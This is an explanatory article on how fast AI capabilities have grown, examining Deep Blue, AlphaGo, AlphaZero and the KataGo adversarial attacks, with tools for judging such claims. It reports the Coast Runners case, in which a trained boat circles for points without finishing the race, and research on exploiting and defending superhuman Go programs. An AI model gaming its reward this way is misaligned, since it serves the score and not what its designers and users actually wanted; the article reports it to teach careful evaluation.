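# How fast AI capabilities have grown, from chess in 1997 to jet aircraft, fusion plasma and chip layout

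## What the examples claim and the terms needed to test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, reading an X-ray or steering an aircraft. The name comes from a summer research project that the mathematician John McCarthy organised at Dartmouth College in 1956. AI systems can do many more kinds of tasks now, and people often cite a short list of achievements to convey how fast that range is growing.

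A typical list of AI advances has four entries. In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2020 a program flying a simulated F-16 beat a human fighter pilot 5–0 in a Pentagon-funded contest, as Wired reported. In 2021 researchers at Google published a method for using a computer to decide where to place the large blocks of a chip. In 2022 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a group of Swiss physicists reported that a trained program had controlled the plasma (very hot, electrically charged gas) inside an experimental fusion machine. The usual conclusion is that AI is mastering harder and harder tasks at an increasing pace.

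Writers draw on a common set of examples, often starting with chess in 1997, but not all of them pick these four. *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022), in the magazine Works in Progress, goes from Deep Blue through Go and poker to protein structures, and concludes that progress was accelerating "at least in some key respects". A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) runs from a Go match in 2016 to a language model passing the bar exam in 2023, as evidence of "extraordinary strides". An essay on OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, goes from Deep Blue to AI that designs integrated circuits as good as those of human engineers.

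Entries with the same name can refer to different results. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) also lists a chip result from 2021, next to molecules and weather forecasts. But that result was for designing small arithmetic circuits for graphics processors, which is a different task from placing large blocks on a chip. A reader who sees both lists could easily mistake the two results for one.

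### Three claims in one list

A list of this kind makes three claims at once:

- A system did a certain task.
- It did the task better than people, or better than the best existing method.
- Successes like this are arriving faster than they used to.

Each needs its own evidence, and a case can support one of them without supporting the others.

Whether a system did a task is usually the easiest thing to establish, since there are logs, witnesses and sometimes television footage. Most of the difficulty is in describing what it did. In 2020, a program won five simulated fights against one pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset and used simulator controls. Summarising that result as "AI can outfly a fighter pilot" leaves out what the organisers observed.

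To claim that a system did better, one has to specify what it was compared with and on what terms. The comparisons in the four cases were very different. In chess, the opponent was Kasparov, the best player in the world. In the jet aircraft case, it was one trained F-16 pilot. Chip layout systems were compared with engineers and the software they already used. In fusion, no person steers the magnets by hand, so the comparison was with other automatic controllers, which engineers had refined over many years. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the fusion team hoped that a trained network would match or perhaps surpass those controllers. That is a much more modest aim than "superhuman" performance, a label some lists apply to all their examples.

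The terms of a comparison include the resources each side may use. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) discusses the criticism that machines get their results with vastly more resources than a human brain has. Its example of a disputed pass is ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet devised as a test of general reasoning. Scores on ARC had risen sharply by early 2025, but the system responsible had exceeded the energy limit in the official rules. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the system passed, depending on whether they care about the answers or the efficiency.

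The claim about speed is different because it concerns the spacing of many cases, so no single case can support it. The gaps on the four-item list are 23 years, one year and one year, which looks like a long lull followed by a burst. Much of that lull comes from the choice of entries. The World Economic Forum (2024) timeline also includes TD-Gammon, a program that in 1992 learned to play backgammon at a level just below the top players. Adding that program, IBM's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the Go match of 2016 and a poker program in 2019 makes the pattern far less dramatic. Progress might still be speeding up, but four dates picked because they were impressive can't settle the question, and such a list leaves out failures and delays. Works in Progress did mention one delay, that in 2022 fully self-driving cars had still not arrived after more than a decade of promises.

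Computing power is one of two other kinds of evidence often used in place of a measurement of speed. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that the computation used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. The caption of their chart, which relies on a later analysis, gives slower rates, with a doubling every 5.7 months until around 2015 and every 9.9 months after that. Growth is enormous at any of these rates, but computation is an input, and the capabilities it produces need not grow at the same rate.

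The other is surprise. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* notes that the Go win came a decade before experts had predicted it. In *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) argues more broadly that very few people expected anything near the pace of the past decade, and that it is becoming hard to name tasks that AI cannot do. A failed forecast is evidence, but it can fail either because progress was faster than the forecasters thought or because the task needed less than they thought. The second reason seems to have mattered in chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told National Geographic that in the early 1990s many experts believed a machine would need human-like intelligence to play at grandmaster level, but Deep Blue reached that level without it.

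Works in Progress quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on how people discount each advance once they understand it: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". No evidence could refute a critic who decides after every success that the task never required intelligence. A fair test sets the standard before looking at the result and applies the same standard to each case.

Many readers also take the list to mean that these systems are now in use, even if that was never claimed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages. Invention is the development of a new AI method, innovation is making a product from it, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use it, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises. A scientific paper can document an invention, but the later stages may follow years afterwards or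 never.

### The basic terms

A *capability* is a task that a system can perform to a stated standard under stated conditions. For example, a phone app might be able to translate a clear photo of an Italian menu into English with no mistake that would change what the diner is served. Without the standard and the conditions, "it can translate" leaves unclear what the app can translate and how accurately.

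A *narrow system* is one that its makers built or trained for one task or one family of closely similar tasks. A camera that reads number plates at a car park exit is narrow, and so was Deep Blue. Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a magazine history of AI, illustrates this by imagining Deep Blue's programmers asking it to identify a face in a photograph after its chess match. A *general-purpose model* is one trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each, such as a chatbot that can both draft a letter and plan meals. Burden and colleagues treat language models as the notable exception in a field of mostly narrow systems. The language model GPT-3, for example, could add numbers, summarise a text or write a poem when users changed only the written instructions.

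All four systems on the list are narrow, so the list may show that specialised systems have reached some difficult domains, but it can't show that any one system has become more versatile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance on a single task, and argues separately, from other evidence, that AI development is moving towards more general systems.

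*Search* means working through possible choices and their consequences in order to pick one. Distillations explains it with the example of guessing a neighbour's four-digit cash-card code. A person might start with the neighbour's year of birth, while a computer can try 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on, needing at most 10,000 attempts. Every extra digit multiplies the work by ten, so an eight-digit code takes up to 100 million. Each extra move that a chess program looks ahead also multiplies the work, so the program needs a way to score positions that it has no time to follow to the end of the game.

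A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. The weights are learned through training rather than written by hand. In the simplest form of training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer for an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Phones typically use such a network to group photos by whose face is in them. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contrasts the handcrafted rules of traditional chess programs with AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, which combined trained networks with a conventional search.

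*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting learns in roughly this way. In software the process is a loop. The system observes its situation, acts, receives a number as its reward, and observes what has changed. Training makes the actions that led to a high total more likely. Later rewards commonly count for a little less than early ones, so the total to maximise is

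r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1. The method has uses well away from games and laboratories. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a textbook, mentions that Facebook used it for sending push notifications.

This training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A cyclist who feels the bicycle tip to the left and steers left without thinking is following a policy, probably learned by trial and error.

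The *reward function* is the formula that scores each state or outcome during training. In the dog example, it is the owner's rule of one biscuit for a proper sit and none for a crouch. Designers have to include everything they care about in it, because training pushes only towards a higher score. Works in Progress describes a system that OpenAI trained on Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The boat kept circling through the same reappearing targets, on fire and crashing into other boats. It outscored human players but never finished the race. Whether the system had the capability to "play Coast Runners better than people" depends on whether the standard is scoring points or finishing the race.

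A *simulator* is a program that imitates the system a policy will act on, such as an aircraft or a plasma. Simulators suit RL because the method needs a great many attempts, most of the early ones are terrible, and a simulated crash does no damage. *Sim-to-real transfer* means using a policy on physical hardware after training it in a simulator. It is like driving a real car on a wet road after practising only in a driving school's simulator. If the simulator modelled the tyres or brakes slightly wrong, the learner discovers the error on the road.

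Finally, a *baseline* is the person, program or method that a system is compared with. A manufacturer can print "proven to clean better" on a box of washing powder whether the powder beat plain water or the leading brand, but plain water is an easier baseline.

### Seven questions for each case

These terms make it possible to put the same seven questions to the chess match, the dogfight, the chip layouts and the fusion experiment:

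1. What exactly was the task, and what did its designers leave out?
2. Did the system run in a simulator or on physical hardware?
3. What information did the system receive, and what actions could it take, compared with the human?
4. What was the baseline?
5. How many trials were there, and who chose them?
6. Have outsiders reproduced the result?
7. Is anyone using the system?

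## Chess: Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

Chess is the simplest of the four cases to describe. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a computer can represent the game exactly, so nobody has to build a simulator. Deep Blue's makers wanted to beat the reigning world champion in a match of several games at tournament speed, which gives each player about three minutes a move.

The time limit affects the result of a chess game almost as much as the opponent does. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, notes that a computer first beat a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) in 1977, in a blitz game where each side had five minutes for all its moves. No computer beat a grandmaster in a regulation game until 1988. Even very strong players make simple mistakes in a hurry, and a program that checks every reply will exploit them.

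### How Deep Blue chose a move

The possible continuations of a chess game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. Chess programmers call one move by one side a *ply*. A player has roughly 35 legal moves on average, so looking four plies ahead leads to 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million, positions.

*Minimax* is a rule for choosing a move from such a tree. The mathematician Claude Shannon outlined a chess program based on it in 1949. The program gives every end position a number, which is high if the position is good for the computer, and then works backwards:

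- If the computer is to move, a position is worth the highest value among the positions that can follow it.
- If the opponent is to move, it is worth the lowest.

Suppose the computer's queen can either take a pawn or retreat. After the retreat, the opponent's best reply leaves the game level, at 0. After the capture, most replies leave the computer a pawn ahead, at +1, but one reply wins the queen, worth about nine pawns, for a net −8. Minimax scores the capture at −8, so the computer retreats. A program that averaged the outcomes might take the pawn and lose its queen if the opponent found that reply.

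*Alpha-beta pruning* gives the same answer as minimax with much less work. Once the program has found the reply that wins the queen, it can stop examining the capture, since the opponent's other replies can't make it any better than the retreat. The saving depends on examining good moves first. With perfect ordering, the program has to establish two things about the position:

- To show that it is worth at least a certain value, the program needs only one good move of its own at each turn, tested against every reply. That takes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 end positions.
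- To show that it is worth no more than that, the program needs all of its own moves but only one good reply to each, which takes another 1,225.

The two sets share one end position, the one that best play by both sides leads to, so the total is 2,449 instead of 1.5 million. With *b* moves per position and an even depth of *d* plies, perfect ordering cuts the count from *b*^*d* to 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. At 12 plies, that means about 3.7 billion end positions instead of 3.4 billion billion. At Deep Blue's average speed, searching the smaller number would take half a minute and the larger about 850 years. No real program orders its moves perfectly, since one that could would not need to search, but Deep Blue got some of the benefit by trying captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

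A search that stops at a fixed depth can also misjudge a position by ending in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is a queen taking a pawn, the program counts the extra pawn but not the opponent's recapture of the queen. *Quiescence search* addresses this by following captures and certain other forcing moves past the normal limit until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search typically multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

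Deep Blue also searched further along lines where one side had little choice. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), trace this feature in *Deep Blue* to a correspondence match that an earlier machine, Deep Thought, lost to Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated deeper than it had. A move that was much better than all the alternatives added "credit" to its line, measured in fractions of a ply. When a side's credit passed two plies, the program used the excess to extend the search. A single forced move changed little, but a run of checks and forced replies added a lot of depth. In the 1997 match, the ordinary search reached about 12 plies, while forcing lines went to about 40.

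The *evaluation function* is the formula that assigns a number to each end position. Deep Blue's was essentially a sum of positive and negative amounts, one for each pattern its chips found in the position. The chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements of rooks and pawns. Some amounts depended on the stage of the game. For example, king safety counted for less as pieces left the board, which made the machine more likely to exchange pieces when its own king was more exposed than its opponent's.

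People chose nearly all of these patterns and values by hand. The team used automated training on the values for pawns that shelter the king, found that it had set them systematically too low, and raised them before the 1997 match. Otherwise Deep Blue had little in common with the trained systems in the other three cases, because it had no neural network and did not learn a policy by trial and error.

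Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors controlling 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The processors searched roughly the first eight plies, and the chips searched the last few. According to Campbell and colleagues, the system averaged 126 million positions a second in searches that lasted more than a minute, and a three-minute search covered every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies. The often-quoted figure of 200 million is close to its speed in quiet positions.

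Deep Blue also used stored information about openings and endgames. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, led the preparation of a hand-made book of about 4,000 opening positions. For positions beyond the book, the machine used statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games to slightly favour moves that strong players had preferred. For endgames, it had databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, though these hardly mattered against Kasparov.

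### The two matches

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at regulation speed. The score was 2–2 after four games. By then, in Hsu's account, Kasparov had worked out the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games easily to take the match 4–2.

IBM's team more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but they thought the search was already good enough and spent most of their time on chess knowledge. They redesigned the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. They added many of the new features in response to problems they had seen in the 1996 games or in practice games against Benjamin. They also made the value of each positional feature adjustable in software, and adjusted these values between games during the match.

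Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, in New York in May 1997, and lost the second. The next three were draws. In the sixth he chose a risky opening that allows a well-known knight sacrifice, reasoning that a computer would not give up a knight unless it had calculated a concrete gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 3½–2½.

Kasparov complained that IBM's team could study hundreds of his games, while he had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead made a quiet bishop move that left him with no counterplay. He thought this too subtle for a computer and suspected that a strong human player had intervened. He asked for the machine's logs, and later for another match.

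IBM denied cheating and said that people had intervened only between games, which the rules allowed. It refused to hand over the logs at the time but later published them on the internet, and it turned down the rematch. No evidence of human help during a game has come to light. The designers describe a feature, very important in the second game, that gave rooks partial credit for standing behind a pawn that might soon capture and open the file. The complaint about preparation has more substance. Players in a human title match can study each other's past games, but Kasparov faced an opponent with almost no public record. In 2016, after researching the match for a book, he said he thought more highly of the Deep Blue team and less highly of the play on both sides.

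### What six games can prove

Chess players measure strength with the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula also works in reverse, from a score *s* to the lead it implies:

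*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.583, which implies a lead of about 58 rating points. Kasparov was rated around 2815, so Hsu put the machine's performance at about 2875, but cautioned against taking the number too seriously because the sample was so small.

Six games were too few to show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. It won two, drew three and lost one. With results that varied this much, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for its true average score per game runs from about 0.28 to 0.88. That corresponds to a rating between 160 points below Kasparov's and 350 points above it, and the method probably understates the uncertainty with so few games. Ruling out luck by the usual standard would take around 80 games at the same average score.

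Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis found he could probably have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

Lesser-known games give better evidence of Deep Blue's strength than the match, which doesn't show whether it or Kasparov was better. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version with 24 chips, outscored the grandmasters who worked on the project by more than three to one. Their ratings averaged in the high 2500s, so Hsu estimated its rating at above 2700, among the ten best players in the world. These were private games against colleagues and should count for somewhat less, but they suggest that the full machine was at Kasparov's level.

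### From a supercomputer to a phone

The question stayed open for several years. In 1998 Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world rankings, lost 4½–1½ to a PC program over six fast games and beat it 1½–½ over two slow ones. The main matches after that were:

| Year | Human player | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
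| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | 5½–½ to the program |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–2 to the program |

Hydra ran on special hardware, but the others were commercial programs on computers that anyone could buy. The 2006 match is in some ways more convincing than the 1997 one. Kramnik was the reigning world champion, he had a copy of the program to practise against before the match, and the organisers barred changes to it during the match apart from limited updates to its opening book. These terms addressed much of what Kasparov had complained about. Kramnik still lost two games and won none, although in one of the losses he overlooked a checkmate on the next move. Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions a second, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average.

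The last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins, one draw and a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had searched over 6,000 times as many.

Engines have kept improving, partly by adding neural networks after DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that a program could learn chess through self-play. By 2025, the strongest engine, Stockfish, was rated above 3,500 on lists based on games between engines, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. The two scales don't match exactly, because top engines rarely play rated games against people. In a 2020 handicap match, the engine Komodo played without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1, so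 the missing knight more than offset the engine's advantage.

The 1997 match was one step in a gradual improvement. Programs reached master level in the early 1980s, beat a grandmaster at regulation speed in 1988, won a close match against the champion in 1997, and were clearly ahead by about 2006. Even the people closest to the work found the timing hard to predict. Hsu wrote in 1999 that his new chip could let a desktop machine beat the world champion in a formal match as early as 2000. A desktop machine did not do so until 2006, when it no longer needed a special chip.

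### Brute force and intelligence

Many researchers thought that Deep Blue's win showed little about intelligence in general. They often called its method "brute force", meaning that the machine had replaced understanding with an enormous amount of calculation. IBM estimated that Kasparov could consider about three positions a second. At that rate, he would need around 240 years to consider the positions Deep Blue searched in three minutes. People had written what chess understanding it had into its chips, feature by feature. Hsu told a reporter after the match that the project was about making tools, not about intelligence.

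Deep Blue relied on more than speed, so "brute force" describes it poorly. Pure calculation would not have reached 12 plies within anyone's lifetime, and speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov in 1996, when Deep Blue was already searching 50 to 100 million positions a second. The most direct evidence that something else mattered comes from tests in early 1997, when a hardware bug slowed a single chess chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu cautioned that these programs had serious weaknesses which his system exploited repeatedly, so the margin is weak evidence of its strength against people.

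A second reply to the critics is that a method unlike human thought can still produce a real capability. Deep Blue played at world-champion level by checking billions of positions, and Kasparov found some of its moves so good that he suspected a person had made them.

A stronger criticism was that Deep Blue's method didn't carry over even to a closely related problem. In the board game Go, a player has about 250 legal moves on average, compared with 35 in chess, and no one had found a good way to write down what makes a position strong. In 1997, many people who had played for less than a year could beat the best Go programs. Two years later, Hsu thought the game might stay out of reach for some time.

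## Go: from hand-written knowledge to self-play

Go has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go's average of about 250 legal moves per turn was enough to make Deep Blue's kind of search impractical. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search 12 plies deep would have to score about 490 trillion end positions. At Deep Blue's average speed, that would take 45 days, compared with half a minute for the same depth in chess.

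Evaluating positions was the other obstacle. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is winning by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and the result depends on which groups will survive and how much territory they will surround. That can depend on stones on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, programs eventually had to learn to evaluate positions for themselves.

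Go programmers found a partial solution. A program can judge a position without a scoring formula by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side wins. Each of these quick games is called a *rollout*. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) uses the results to decide which moves to explore next, so it searches deepest along the promising lines. By 2015, programs of this kind played at a strong amateur level.

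### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Both were *convolutional* networks, which are common in image recognition and look for the same small patterns at every point of a picture or, here, the board.

The *policy network* reduced the number of moves to consider by assigning a probability to each legal move in a position. The team first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen in training, it picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier result.

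The team then improved a copy of this network through *self-play*, in which a system trains by playing current or earlier copies of itself. The copy received a reward of +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing, and nothing for any move before the end. In each game it played a randomly chosen earlier version, so that it wouldn't learn tricks that worked only against the latest version. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

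The *value network* predicted the winner from a given position, so the search did not have to look as far ahead. Training it on complete human games failed at first. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results. The team instead generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, which largely solved the problem.

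AlphaGo's search combined these parts by repeating four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u* until it reaches the edge of the tree. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it.
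2. **Expansion.** The program adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies a *P* for each legal move there.
3. **Evaluation.** The program scores the position as (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*, where *v* is the value network's prediction and *z* is the result of one fast rollout. An equal mix, with λ = 0.5, worked best.
4. **Backup.** The program adds this score to the averages of all the moves that led to the position.

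Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.4 and move B a probability of 0.1, and the bonus is exactly *P* / (1 + *N*). The search tries A first. If the result is −0.3, A's total becomes −0.3 + 0.4/2 = −0.1, which is below B's 0.1, so the search tries B next. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only on human games than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had taught the network to focus on a single best move. AlphaGo therefore used human games to train the network that proposed moves, and self-play to train its value network.

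### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, running on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version, with 1,202 ordinary and 176 graphics processors, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board before.

Lee Sedol, unlike Fan Hui, was one of the world's best players and had won 18 international titles. In March 2016, a new version of AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul, according to a University of Alberta timeline of computer Go. This version ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

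Five games, like Deep Blue's six, are weak evidence of relative strength. A player who wins four of five games might have a true winning rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. A later version, AlphaGo Master, provided stronger evidence in January 2017 by winning all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. A program with a true winning rate of 95 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of winning 60 in a row.

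### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started with random moves and learned entirely through self-play, using no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that gives both move probabilities, **p**, and a predicted result, *v*, and dropped the rollouts.

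In each position of a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded how often it tried each move. These shares, written **π**, usually favour better moves than **p** does, because the search has looked ahead. The program chose its move according to **π**, played the game to the end and recorded the result, *z*. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

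The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third penalises large weights, where θ stands for all the weights and *c* is a small constant. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that the result suggests systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise.

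The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In DeepMind's own tests, a more modern network design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about another 600. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it had the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but used human games and some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained from scratch for 40 days on 29 million games, still beat it 89–11.

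AlphaGo Zero also learned things in an unusual order. People learn early to read a "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training.

### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the parts that depended on the symmetry of Go and kept nearly all settings the same for the three games. They trained a separate network for each game, so although the training method was general, each network could play only one game.

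| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and another 64 to train the network. A single TPU would have taken about five years to play the chess games. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million.

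People who knew Stockfish well objected to the chess result. Both programs had one minute for every move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves and use it on hard ones, as it would in a normal game. It also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which is little for a program running 64 parallel searches. The hardware was also hard to compare, because Stockfish can't use TPUs. DeepMind said the settings corresponded to computer chess tournament conditions.

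DeepMind published results from a longer match in December 2018, with three hours a game for each program plus 15 seconds a move, and far more memory for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, according to Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*. On the Elo formula, the first match implied a lead of about 100 points and the second about 52, so AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program. The critics were probably right that the original conditions exaggerated its lead, although slower games also tend to produce more draws, which would narrow the gap anyway.

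Critics could still fairly object to how much computing AlphaZero used. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, told Scientific American that the program could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

### What carried over to other tasks

AlphaZero could play tens of millions of games because a board game can be simulated exactly with little computing power. A short program can apply the rules of chess perfectly, so the game in training is the same as the game in the match. In training, AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds to choose a chess move. The rules also determine who has won, so a program that learns to score better has learned to play better. The boat in Coast Runners learned to do something else because its score was only a rough guide to winning the race.

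Many real tasks have neither feature. No program can calculate how a patient with chronic back pain will respond to an exercise plan. The results take months, and the doctor and patient may disagree about whether success means less pain or more movement. A head teacher can try a new timetable perhaps once a year. Driving has a fairly clear aim, but a driving simulator can only approximate what other people on the road will do.

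Other tasks have one of these features, or part of one. Flight and plasma simulators cost much less than real flights and experiments, but they are only approximate. A computer can measure the wiring in a chip layout exactly, but short wiring doesn't guarantee a good chip. Self-play needs an opponent whose role a copy of the system can play, so it suits dogfights well but has no obvious use in controlling plasma.

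Chess and Go also let both players see the whole board. In a commentary on AlphaZero, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team contrasted them with poker, where players can't see all of their opponents' cards. *Fortune* reported that he thought researchers needed a new generation of games.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

Match results and Elo ratings measure *average-case* strength, or how well a program does against a range of opponents who are trying to play well. *Worst-case* strength is how well it does against the opponent best at exploiting its weaknesses. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

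Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, and is one of several programs in which people outside DeepMind have reproduced the method. Both amateurs and professionals use it to analyse their games.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could not see KataGo's weights, but it could feed positions to KataGo's network and use the outputs to predict KataGo's replies during its own search.

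The first adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This attack worked when KataGo played without search, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

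KataGo lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games to this adversary when using 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations a move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour a move on a high-end home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

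The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is a bad Go player that even amateurs can beat.

Kasparov had complained that Deep Blue's team could study his games, and KataGo's opponent had gone further by practising against an exact copy of it. But the trick works without such practice, so this isn't a good reason to discount the result. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the trick against several other top Go programs.

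KataGo plays far better than any person in ordinary games, but a person who knows about the ring can beat it, so the description "superhuman at Go" needs that qualification.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with rings in them. The retrained program soon beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others could withstand newly trained adversaries.

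Wu's defence did not stop new attacks. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a new adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, but 27 per cent when it ran 65,536. Another adversary won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations. The researchers also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

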